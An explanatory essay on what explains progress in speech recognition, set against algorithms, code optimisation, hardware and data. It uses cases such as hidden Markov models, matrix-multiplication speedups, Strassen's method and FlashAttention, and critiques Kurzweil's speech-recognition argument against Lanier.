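# Algorithms or software engineering: what explains progress in speech recognition and other AI

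## How speech recognition works and why its progress is disputed

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts spoken language into written text. Speech recognisers in 2026 far outperform those of 1985, but people disagree about why. The possible explanations are better algorithms (procedures for solving a problem, stated independently of any programming language or machine), better engineering of the code, faster hardware, and more recorded speech and text for recognisers to learn from. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that software had not improved as hardware had, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in 2001 with speech recognition as his example.

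The size of the gain is hard to state because the task has widened. Around 1990, Juang and Rabiner reported that several advanced systems got 96% of words right when speakers kept to a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. No system of the time could reliably recognise ordinary conversation. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) claims that its newest recogniser has an error rate of 1.19% on clear audiobook recordings and 2.24% on noisier ones. These are the developer's own figures, and they are for read speech. Comparing the older 4% error rate with the newer 1% misses much of the progress, because the newer system works in 30 languages and without the old limits on vocabulary and grammar.

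Forecasters care what caused past progress because hardware, data, algorithms and code tuning improve at different rates and have different limits. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) describe Moore's law as the prediction that the amount of computing a given sum can buy doubles every 12 to 18 months. At the slower rate, it would grow about 100-fold in ten years. The limit they described was heat. Higher clock speeds would have begun to melt the silicon, so manufacturers had turned to parallel processors, which most designers of speech algorithms had not prepared for. Data is limited by transcription, because recordings are plentiful but accurate transcripts are expensive. Algorithms don't improve on a regular schedule, and tuning the code of a fixed algorithm can improve it only as far as the machine allows. A forecaster who attributes past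 progress to hardware will therefore extrapolate from chip prices, while one who credits data will ask how much usable speech is left to collect.

### From sound to words

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the classical recogniser into four parts: feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) uses the phrase "grey whales" as an example to explain this design.

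The sound of "grey" runs into "whales" without a break, and listeners supply the gap they hear. Since the sound doesn't mark where words begin and end, the recogniser starts by measuring its spectrum (how much energy there is at each frequency) over a window of about 20 milliseconds. It then moves the window on by 10 milliseconds and measures again. Each step is called a frame, and a second of speech has 100 of them. If the phrase lasts 0.8 seconds, it produces 80 spectra. The recogniser reduces each spectrum to about a dozen numbers, called features, which keep its broad shape and drop detail such as the pitch of the voice.

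The acoustic model scores how well a stretch of frames fits each speech unit, usually a phoneme, one of the basic sounds of the language. "Grey whales" has seven phonemes, including the same vowel in both words. The vowel looks different in each word because the mouth moves into it from a different sound and then on to a different one. The better classical systems therefore used separate models of the same phoneme for different neighbouring sounds. A lexicon, which lists each word with its phonetic spelling, connects phonemes to words.

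In most accents "whales" and "wails" sound identical, so the acoustic model gives "grey whales" and "grey wails" the same score. The recognizer chooses between them using a language model, which scores how probable a sequence of words is. In the classical design, the language model is a table of probabilities for each word given the one or two words before it. Developers estimate these probabilities from millions of words of text.

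The recogniser then looks for the word sequence W that makes the following product as large as possible, where X stands for the features:

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability of the words given the sound, which is the quantity of interest. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ possible ten-word sentences, far too many to score one at a time, so a practical recogniser depends on a search algorithm that finds the best sequence, or nearly the best, while scoring only a tiny fraction of them.

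A modern end-to-end system replaces the separate models with one neural network. Its encoder turns the frames into an internal representation, which the network uses to compute the probability of each possible piece of text directly. Developers train all parts of the network together on recordings paired with transcripts, so it needs no pronunciation lexicon and no fixed division between acoustic model and language model.

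### A small hidden Markov model

For decades the standard acoustic model was the hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model of speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. An HMM for one phoneme typically has three states, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Because speech runs one way in time, the model either stays in its current state or moves forward at each frame. Since it can stay in a state for any number of frames, the same model fits a vowel whether it is spoken slowly or quickly.

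In the version that Makhoul and Schwartz describe, the recogniser replaces each frame's spectrum with the nearest of 256 stored templates, and every state has a table giving the probability of each template. To show the arithmetic, this example uses only three templates, A, B and C, with invented numbers.

| State | Stay | Move on | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
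| 1 (beginning) | 0.4 | 0.5 to state 2, 0.1 to state 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 (middle) | 0.5 | 0.5 to state 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 (end) | 0.6 | 0.4 out of the phoneme | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose four frames arrive and their nearest templates are A, B, B, C. One route through the model is 1, 2, 2, 3. Its probability is the product of its output and transition probabilities, 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.0134. For the same frames, the route 1, 1, 2, 3 has a probability of about 0.0027, roughly a fifth as high. Six routes start in state 1 and leave from state 3 after four frames, and 1, 2, 2, 3 is the most probable. The states are called "hidden" because an observer who sees only A, B, B, C cannot know which route produced the frames. To recognise speech, the machine repeats the calculation with the models of all the other phonemes and chooses the one that scores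 highest.

A training algorithm sets the probabilities in the real tables. It adjusts them in about five passes over the recordings, until the models give the training speech the highest probability it can find. It needs a transcript and the lexicon, but nobody has to mark where each sound starts and stops. Makhoul and Schwartz say that training takes a lot of computing and little human labour. This complicates the question of credit, because the HMM is an algorithm, but a good part of its merit is that it turns computing and recorded speech into accuracy.

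### Measuring a recogniser

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a recogniser substitutes, deletes or inserts, as a percentage of the words spoken. If a speaker says "please send the grey whales report to the harbour office" and the output is "please send the great whales report to harbour office", the recogniser has substituted "great" for "grey" and deleted the second "the". Two errors in ten spoken words make a word error rate of 20%. Because inserted words count too, the rate can exceed 100%.

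A word error rate depends on the recogniser, the recordings and the scoring rule. For Whisper Large v3, an open model from OpenAI, Alibaba's report lists a rate of 1.86% on the clear audiobook recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking that covered 86 systems in March 2026, gives it an average of 7.44% over several English test sets, which include meetings and earnings calls. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.3% on dictated messages read aloud in a quiet room. Both the speech and the scoring contribute to the differences. The leaderboard converts number words to digits and removes fillers such as "um" before counting errors, while Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation firm, count "seven" as an error where the user wanted "7".

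A single average error rate also hides where a system fails. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, recognisers from Zoom and OpenAI had similar error rates on quiet speech, at 7.4% and 7.3%, but on whispers the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. One person read all the messages and whispered only 16 of them, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Zoom's system also dropped many whispered words in a second test with 107 speakers. Software outside the recogniser can cause errors too. When Mansoor and colleagues ran the Whisper recogniser behind a speech detector that discarded audio it took for silence, the error rate on whispers rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

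The real-time factor measures speed as processing time divided by the length of the audio. A machine that takes 30 seconds to process a minute of speech has a real-time factor of 0.5, and anything below 1 is faster than real time. Dictation needs a value below 1, or the text falls further behind the speaker as they talk.

Neither number means much unless one knows how hard the task was. Vocabulary size, the number of different words a system can output, is an obvious but rather poor measure of difficulty. Makhoul and Schwartz argue that how freely words may follow one another matters more, and perplexity measures this. For a test text of M words to which the language model gives a total probability P, the perplexity is P raised to the power −1/M. If the model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means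 that the recogniser faces, on average, the equivalent of four equally likely words at each step. Perplexity equals vocabulary size when every word is always equally likely, but in real language it is usually far lower. Makhoul and Schwartz's rule of thumb is that the error rate rises with the square root of perplexity, so a task with four times the perplexity produces about twice the errors.

The other condition to check is whose voice the system was built for. A speaker-dependent recogniser is trained on recordings of the person who will use it, while a speaker-independent one has to work for people whose voices were not in its training data. For an equal amount of training speech, Makhoul and Schwartz put the error rate of speaker-independent systems at about four times that of speaker-dependent ones, and they estimated that speaker-independent systems needed some 15 times as much data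 to match them. Sphinx, built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1987, was the first speaker-independent system to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Comparing 1985 with 2026 therefore means comparing systems that mostly had to be trained on their user's voice with ones that don't need this training.

### Fewer errors, or the same errors at lower cost

People who dispute the credit for this progress often conflate two kinds of gain: making fewer errors, and making the same errors with less computing, on a cheaper machine. Makhoul and Schwartz, who reported the two separately, wrote that the word error rate had fallen by more than a factor of five over roughly a decade, while better search algorithms and faster computers had together made recognition several orders of magnitude faster. Systems that ran in real time on an ordinary workstation still made more errors than the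 best research systems, though less than twice as many.

Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for desktop computers that took 15 years to develop, is almost purely a gain of the second kind. Huang and colleagues write that it stood out for simplified algorithms with a better trade-off between cost and performance, and did not owe its success to radically new algorithms with lower error rates. James Baker, one of the three authors, led its development, so this is an insider's account, though a modest one. The company said it aimed for the best recognition that could run in real time on the current generation of desktop machines. Each new generation of chips can therefore run a model that needs more computation, but a buyer who compares two versions sees only that the newer one makes fewer mistakes.

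Current systems show the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, where Srivastav and colleagues ran the open models on one type of graphics processor, the most accurate had an average word error rate of 5.42% and processed audio 525 times faster than real time. A much faster model, from Nvidia, ran at 6,400 times real time with an error rate of 8.96%. The first takes about seven seconds to transcribe an hour of speech, and the second just over half a second. Which is better depends on whether the buyer more urgently needs accuracy or processing capacity. Since both ran on the same hardware, the twelvefold difference in speed comes from the design of the models and the code that runs them.

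The two kinds of gain can also be converted into each other, which makes progress hard to attribute. If a better search algorithm cuts the computation needed for recognition tenfold, the developer can keep the saving or use it to run a larger model that makes fewer errors. In the second case, someone looking only at the error rate will credit the larger model. Faster machines also reduced errors more slowly and indirectly, by helping researchers develop better algorithms. Makhoul and Schwartz list a faster research cycle as one of four causes of the fall in errors, along with shared collections of speech, better acoustic models and better language models. Faster search and faster workstations had let researchers finish a large experiment overnight and try something else the next day.

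Practitioners explain the progress differently. Huang and colleagues name the statistical approach to recognition as the main driving force, "supported by" computing infrastructure and massive training data. Yet *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* concludes that the basic learning and decoding algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years, and that the systems' power came mainly from very large datasets, with a million times more computing available for training than in 1976. Alibaba's team, writing in 2026, credits more data, larger models and the use of large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Some of the disagreement is about the word "basic". By 2014 neural networks had taken over a central job inside the HMM, estimating how probable each sound is in each state, and error rates had dropped significantly as a result. Someone who calls that a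 new algorithm will credit algorithms with more of the gain than someone who calls it an old idea that computers had finally become powerful enough to run.

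## Algorithms, code optimisation and software productivity: three meanings of software progress

People who argue about whether software has kept up with hardware often mean different things by "better software". They may mean that the algorithm is better, that the program runs faster, or that programmers get more done in a day. A speech recogniser can improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another.

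An algorithmic improvement is a better method, whose gains would remain if someone rewrote the program in another language and ran it on another machine. In machine learning, the term "algorithm" also covers the model's design and its training method. The hidden Markov model is an algorithm in this sense, since a person could work through its tables by hand.

Code optimisation makes a fixed algorithm run faster, or in less memory, on a given machine, with the same or nearly the same output. A better algorithm can also give the same output sooner, so getting the same output with less time or memory is not enough to identify code optimisation. The saving must also come from how the program uses the machine, so it may shrink or disappear on a different one.

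Software productivity is how much working, maintainable software a team produces per unit of labour. It doesn't measure how fast the software runs. Kurzweil's estimate of productivity growth uses this meaning, and a recogniser's error rate is poor evidence for or against it.

### One multiplication, 53,000 times faster

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that transistors cannot get much smaller, so further gains in computing will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware architecture. It shows what rewriting code can do using the multiplication of two large matrices, or grids of numbers. Schardl, a co-author, gives timings for each step of the rewriting in an MIT lecture, *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023). His matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, so the job takes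 about 69 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. Every version below does the same arithmetic.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler's optimisation settings switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Work shared among processor cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
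| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because its interpreter decodes each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand. Reordering the loops changes only the order in which the program accesses the numbers, but this affects speed because a processor fetches memory in short runs of neighbouring values, typically eight at a time for numbers of this size. A program that reads along a row uses all eight, but one that reads down a column uses only one. Splitting the matrices into blocks helps for a similar reason. Each block fits into the cache, a small fast memory on the chip, so the program can finish with it before fetching the next. Vector instructions apply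 one operation to several numbers at once.

The last version ran at about 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so further tuning of the same arithmetic could gain at most another factor of 2.4 on that machine. The starting point was also unusually slow. An experienced Python programmer would call an existing library written in a faster language, so few real programs could be sped up by a factor of 53,000.

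Schardl then moved to a newer machine, whose theoretical peak was more than five times as high. The block version, unchanged, ran only 1.2 times faster, at 1.09 seconds. New vector code, written by hand for that processor, cut the time to 0.052 seconds, so most of the benefit of the new hardware came only after the program was rewritten. Another rewrite halved the number of reads from the fastest cache but ran slower, at 0.063 seconds, because it depended on instructions that only one part of the processor could execute. Schardl suggests that it might be faster on the next generation of chips. Algorithmic gains depend less on which processor runs the program.

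### Fewer operations

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Cut each matrix into quarters, so that A₁₂, for instance, is the top right quarter of A. The ordinary method needs eight products of quarters, two for each quarter of the result. The top right quarter of the result is

A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂

Strassen's method computes the top-right quarter of the result from two different products, A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) and (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂. Adding them cancels the unwanted term A₁₁B₂₂ and leaves the right answer, A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. This quarter still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other quarters, and seven products are enough for all four. It then computes each of the seven the same way, by splitting its matrices into quarters.

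Doubling the size of the matrices therefore requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. For matrices with 4,096 (2¹²) rows, applying the method repeatedly until the blocks are single numbers reduces the count from 8¹² to 7¹², or from about 69 billion to 14 billion. This fivefold reduction is the same in Python and C, and on any machine.

The saving in time is smaller because Strassen's method needs more additions, and it runs faster overall only when the matrices are relatively large, according to *A High Performance Parallel Strassen Implementation*. Operation counts are also a poor guide to speed. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel warn in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code* that straightforward programs based on the algorithms with the fewest operations are often at least ten times slower than the best possible. At this size, well-tuned code for the ordinary method would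 easily beat Strassen's method in plain Python. But tuning can't take a program past the machine's peak speed, while Strassen's advantage in multiplications grows by another 14% each time the matrices double in size.

### Writing software faster

The fastest program in Schardl's table is also the hardest to write and maintain. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) lists correctness, clarity, maintainability and portability among the properties that matter more than speed, and programmers often give up speed to get them.

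*Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum by Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson, gives an example from speech recognition. A developer who needs a program that recognises "yes" and "no" may restrict an existing large-vocabulary recogniser to those two answers. This takes less time to develop, but the program wastes computation on words it will never output. If each such reuse is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, a program with twenty layers of reuse is only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, as efficient as it could be. Higher productivity can therefore produce slower software, which anyone judging progress by speed alone would count as a decline.

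*No Silver Bullet*, by the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986), is the classic argument that no single large gain in software productivity is to come. Brooks divides the difficulty of programming into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty is working out what the software must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty is expressing that design in a programming language, on a machine with limited speed and memory. He gives several reasons why the essential part won't go away. Nearly all the parts of a large program are different, so it can't be simplified by repetition as a building can. It must also fit interfaces that other people designed for their own reasons, its users keep asking for more, and no drawing captures its structure.

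The argument then becomes arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a fraction a of all effort, a tool that abolished it completely would multiply productivity by

1 / (1 − a)

If half the effort is accidental, removing all of it can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the effort to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that so much was left. He wrote that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain, which would mean that those languages removed at least four-fifths of the earlier work and left less for later tools to remove. He expected little help from speech recognition for the same reason: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

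Brooks claimed only that no single development, in technology or management, promised a tenfold improvement within a decade. He did expect one from many innovations pursued together. He also thought hardware was the exception, because no other technology in history had improved its price-performance by six orders of magnitude in 30 years. If he was right, software could improve far more slowly than hardware and still do well compared with other technologies.

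The weak point is the size of a, which Brooks judged from experience rather than measured. The limit also applies only to tools that leave all the design to the programmer.

Brad Cox, a software developer, put a scanned copy of Brooks's article online with a preface saying that he had written a book and founded a company because he disagreed with the article's main conclusion. Cox wanted a market in ready-made software components, whose makers would earn money whenever other people used them. Programmers could then buy a good design instead of repeating the essential work. Brooks had himself argued for part of this idea. He called buying software instead of building it the most radical solution available, and observed that having n copies of a program in use multiplies its developers' productivity by n.

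Counted that way, gains far above tenfold are easy to find. A small team can now add an existing recogniser to its product in far less time than it would take to build one, so by the definition above its productivity has risen. The gain is real, but it doesn't mean anybody writes new recognisers faster. Brooks also traced the demand for packaged software to cheaper hardware. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Later, the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not, and adapted the payroll to the package. Some of the apparent gain in programming was therefore an effect of falling hardware prices.

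### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is the hardest case to classify as either an algorithm or a code optimisation. It is a method for running transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots and many recent speech recognisers. Transformers use an operation called attention, which scores every position in the input against every other. An input of N positions produces a grid of N² scores, and a function called softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one. The usual program writes the whole grid to the graphics processor's main memory and then reads it back.

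*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by working on one block at a time in the chip's own memory, which is about ten times as fast but very small. Softmax divides by a sum over the entire row, which the program can't finish computing until it reaches the last block. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping a running maximum and a running sum.

Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1, 3 and 0. To avoid very large numbers, the program subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials. The first block, 2 and 1, has a maximum of 2 and a sum of 1 + e⁻¹, or 1.368. The second block, 3 and 0, has a maximum of 3 and a sum of 1 + e⁻³, or 1.050. The program multiplies the first sum by e⁻¹ to rescale it to the new maximum, then adds the second, which gives 1.553. Computing the whole row at once gives the same number, so the model's output doesn't change, apart from rounding.

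Dao and colleagues timed both methods on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than the standard method because, during training, it recomputes some values that the standard method would store. It still runs almost six times faster because it moves less data, which took most of the time in the standard method.

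*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls the method a redesign of the exact attention algorithm, while *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) groups it with efforts to optimise the computation of attention. There is a good case for calling it an algorithm. One can write down its steps without naming a chip, and the amount of data it moves is proportional to N²d²/M, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each position and M is the size of the fast memory. Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can do fundamentally better across the whole range of M they consider.

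For explaining progress in AI, though, FlashAttention belongs with code optimisation. The model computes the same function as before, and the gain depends on a difference in speed between two kinds of memory. On a machine with a single, uniformly fast memory, FlashAttention would probably be slower than the standard method because it does extra arithmetic. The classification matters for measurement, because counting arithmetic operations would show a small step backwards, while counting hours of processor time would show a large advance.

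Dao and colleagues also describe a variant that skips whole blocks of the grid. It is two to four times faster than the exact version, but its output is only approximate. Leaving out part of the calculation reduces the work on any machine, so the variant is a new algorithm. Even the exact version can improve accuracy indirectly, because faster code makes longer inputs practical. This is partly why a transformer using it reached 61.4% on Path-X, a test with inputs of about 16,000 positions on which earlier transformers had done no better than chance.

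### Other borderline cases

Pruning in a search is algorithmic. A recogniser builds up many partial sentences at once and drops those that score far below the best, so it examines fewer candidates on any machine. Some pruning rules drop only candidates that provably cannot win. These leave the output unchanged but are still algorithmic, for the same reason as Strassen's method. Speech recognisers usually use riskier rules, because a partial sentence that scores badly at first may turn out to be the right one, and the recogniser cannot recover it once it has been dropped.

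Somebody has to tune how far below the best a candidate may fall. This setting is part of the algorithm, as is the size of the adjustments to a neural network at each training step, because a good value is still useful after the code is rewritten. Tuning the block size in matrix multiplication, by contrast, is code optimisation, because the best value depends on the size of the cache.

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. On Schardl's newer machine, a vector register, which holds the numbers that one instruction works on, has room for eight 64-bit numbers or sixteen 32-bit ones. Halving the precision can therefore double the arithmetic that each instruction does. This is code optimisation as long as the output stays nearly the same, because the extra speed comes from the chip. Sometimes lower precision changes the output more than that, and training can fail. *Why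 Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses this problem for FlashAttention. If developers have to change the training method to prevent such failures, the change is algorithmic, even though they made it to save time.

Fixing a bug that lowers accuracy is neither an algorithmic advance nor code optimisation. It changes the output, which code optimisation does not, but the algorithm stays the same and the program now carries it out correctly. The gain belongs to software engineering. One repair is little evidence about productivity, though a team that ships fewer such bugs for the same labour is more productive. Bugs can also distort comparisons between methods. If the program for the old method had a bug and the program for the new one doesn't, the new method gets credit for the repair.

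Cleaning the training data counts as progress in data. Correcting the transcripts and retraining the same program may raise accuracy without changing the code or the model. Training on the old transcripts would bring the old errors back. The cleaning may itself use a clever algorithm, which is one reason published estimates of algorithmic progress in AI often include improvements in data quality.

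An algorithm that is practical only on graphics processors is still an algorithm, because an ordinary processor would produce the same output if it ran for long enough. Suppose training takes five days on a graphics processor and fifty times as long on an ordinary one. Few researchers would wait 250 days for one experiment, so in practice the method comes into use only when the hardware is available. The errors fall because of the algorithm, but they fall in that year rather than a decade later because of the hardware. Neither would have produced the gain alone, so no definition can divide the credit between them.

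### Where the line is a convention

Software productivity is easy to distinguish from the other two meanings because it is measured in people's labour, not in the machine's work or the quality of its output. Algorithmic improvement and code optimisation are also easy to tell apart in extreme cases. Strassen's method is an algorithmic improvement because it removes multiplications on every machine. Turning on a compiler's optimisation settings leaves the method unchanged, so it counts only as code optimisation.

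For cases in between, the answer depends on how much detail one includes in "the algorithm". Schardl's table has two such steps, the reordered loops and the split into blocks. Both change the order of the procedure in a way that one could describe on paper, without changing the amount of arithmetic. Calling them algorithmic would move a factor of about 15 out of the 53,000 from code to algorithms, and leave about 3,500 for everything else. What counts as "nearly the same output" is also a convention. A rise in the word error rate from 5.0% to 5.1% may be acceptable in a dictation program if it then runs twice as fast, but a developer competing for first place on a public ranking would count it as a different result.

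## Kurzweil's speech recognition argument, premise by premise

Lanier and Kurzweil were arguing about whether computers would soon exceed human intelligence. Kurzweil expected them to, and relied heavily on the exponential fall in the price of computing. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argues against six beliefs behind this kind of expectation. One is that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and capacity. Speech recognition came up in the argument over that belief.

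### Lanier's claim

Lanier wrote that software showed "a reverse Moore's Law". As processors became faster and memory cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the gain. His main explanation was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small fault can stop a program instead of making its output slightly worse. As a program grows, more of its code is old, and programmers spend more time reconciling pieces that other people wrote for other purposes.

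Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 it took about an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with far more storage, and indexing took all night. His explanation was partly mathematical, since doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the time needed to solve it. As an invented example, suppose the processor is 100 times faster, the disk holds 100 times as many files, and the work grows as the number of files to the power 1.5. The work is then 1,000 times greater, and indexing takes ten times as long. Lanier also pointed to a simpler cause. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read from disks, so the processor may have spent much of the night waiting for data.

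Neither cause means that the indexing program got worse. It had far more text to index, and it may have handled each file faster than the old program. The example shows that a user can buy much faster hardware and still wait longer, which is a weaker claim than a reverse Moore's law.

In the same passage Lanier admitted that he was not being entirely fair, because speech recognition and language translation had improved. He then narrowed his claim, saying that "our core techniques and technologies for software" had not kept up with hardware. He didn't define these, but his complaints were mostly about operating systems and the way programmers work. Elsewhere in the essay, he said the "Great Shame" of computer science is that people don't seem able to write software much better as computers get much faster. This claim is largely about software productivity and reliability, so a better speech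 recogniser does little to refute it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Lanier's essay in *One Half an Argument* (2001), also published on the website Edge. He compared a speech recognition package from 1985 with one from 2001. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts the comparison in a table, adds a product from 1995, and dates the last column 2000 instead of 2001.

| | 1985 | 1995 | 2000 |
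|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Continuous speech | No | No | Yes |
| Training by the user (minutes) | 180 | 60 | 5 |
| Accuracy | Poor | Fair | Good |

Kurzweil knew these products firsthand. His company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, introduced the first 1,000-word recogniser for separately spoken words in 1985, according to *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands*, a report by the Advanced Technology Program, a US government fund that later supported the firm. The 1985 column probably describes that product.

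He did not set out his reasoning in steps, but it needs four premises to work as an answer to Lanier:

1. The later package was much better and much cheaper.
2. Price, vocabulary and the other rows measure how good the software is.
3. The improvement came from the software and not from the computer running it.
4. Speech recognition is typical of software in general.

Nobody seriously disputes that buyers got a far better product for far less money. The trouble starts with what the rows measure.

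### What the price leaves out

A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so its price depends on how many copies the seller expects to sell and what competitors charge. Speech Technology's *Speech's Price War* called the cost of large-vocabulary recognisers "in some ways" artificial for this reason. It gave the example of a system that had cost about $30,000. Less than six years later, buyers could get a similar one for almost nothing. If the price of similar systems can fall that much in six years, a hundredfold fall over 16 years is weak evidence of technical progress.

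The price also leaves out the computer. Pen-Based Computing, a trade journal, reported that Kurzweil's company sold the first version of its VOICE program for Windows with a sound board that had its own signal-processing chip. Later products did the same work on the PC's main processor, so buyers paid for that hardware when they bought the PC, and the price of the dictation package fell. Kurzweil doesn't say whether the $5,000 price in 1985 included a board, but if it did, some of the fall in his software price was a fall in the price of hardware.

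Including the computer makes the price drop much smaller. If the 1985 package ran on a $5,000 machine and the 2001 package on a $1,500 one, the total cost fell from $10,000 to $1,550, a factor of about six instead of 100. These computer prices are only illustrative, and most buyers also used their PCs for other things, so the fair figure lies somewhere between the two.

Development costs are missing as well. The Advanced Technology Program paid $1.7 million of the $2.4 million that Kurzweil's company spent on a continuous-speech project between 1994 and 1997. We can't tell from a retail price of $50 how much labour went into a program or who paid for that labour.

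### Vocabulary as a yardstick

The hundredfold growth in vocabulary, the most impressive-looking technical figure in the table, is a poor measure of how much the recogniser had improved. Perplexity, the effective number of choices at each step, is a better guide to difficulty, as Makhoul and Schwartz argued. A recogniser with 1,000 words and no language model has a perplexity of 1,000. One with 100,000 words and a good language model might have a perplexity of only 200, so its task would be easier despite a vocabulary 100 times larger.

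A larger vocabulary doesn't need proportionally more computing either. Makhoul and Schwartz describe a workstation that handled 20,000-word dictation in real time and had about three times the power of a machine that ran a 2,000-word task. If every tenfold increase in vocabulary took three times the power, going from 1,000 words to 100,000 would take nine times the power. The two tasks differed in other ways, so this is only a rough guide. If processors doubled in price-performance every year, as Kurzweil believed, a ninefold gain would have taken a little over three years.

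Adding the words is also fairly easy in a recogniser built from models of phonemes. The developer adds each word's pronunciation to the lexicon and the word itself to the language model. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, the error rate on the added words is about twice as high without new recordings. Users still benefit from the additions, because the recogniser gets every word outside its vocabulary wrong. The benefit shrinks as the vocabulary grows, since later additions are mostly rare words.

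Vocabulary size was a poor guide to quality in the products on sale at the time. Kurzweil's company introduced a 20,000-word recogniser in 1987, only two years after its 1,000-word one. The table gives half that number, 10,000 words, for 1995. The first Windows version of Kurzweil VOICE included about 200,000 words, twice as many as the 2001 package, but its users still had to pause between words.

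The table may describe what a typical buyer got for the money rather than the largest vocabulary available. Even so, its tenfold steps depend on which products Kurzweil picked. In a postscript to his essay, Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the more points he added to his graphs, the clearer the exponential trends became. For vocabulary, adding the products of 1987 and the early 1990s makes the trend less clear.

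Accuracy would be a better measure, but Kurzweil describes it without giving figures. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) says that the first version of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, released in 1997, got about 75% of words right after 45 minutes of training, and that the 2007 version got about 95% right. These are a journalist's round numbers and no substitute for a controlled test, but if they are roughly correct, early users of continuous dictation had to correct about one word in four. A table showing only vocabulary and price would not show this.

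### Continuous speech and Moore's law

Moving from separate words to continuous speech was a real advance. Users of the 1985 product paused after every word, so silence marked where each word ended and the recogniser could process one word at a time. In continuous speech a word might end at any frame, so the search has to track many possible ways of dividing the sound into words. Neighbouring words also alter each other's sounds. Modelling this can cut the error rate by about 20%, according to Makhoul and Schwartz, but it adds substantially to the computation.

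Continuous speech recognition therefore depends heavily on fast machines. Kurzweil (1999), describing his company's work in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, says that speech recognition needs a lot of computer speed and memory, and that personal computers had just become fast enough for fully continuous speech "courtesy of Moore's Law". Two years later he used the same advance as evidence of progress in software.

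The two statements don't contradict each other, because a fast enough computer is useless without a program to run on it. Kurzweil's company had spent years building and improving its continuous recogniser. Oberteuffer (1995), in *Commercial applications of speech interface technology*, credited both cheap, powerful microprocessors and improved algorithms with driving the industry. But to answer Lanier, Kurzweil needs to show how much of the gain came from software, and his figure includes the hardware's contribution.

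### What faster machines could not have done

Kurzweil's best evidence is the row on training time. A new user trains the recogniser by reading aloud to it, and a faster processor doesn't make people read faster. Three hours for 1,000 words is about 11 seconds per word, enough for the user to record every word several times. Five minutes for 100,000 words is three milliseconds per word, so the user of the later package can have spoken only a tiny part of its vocabulary.

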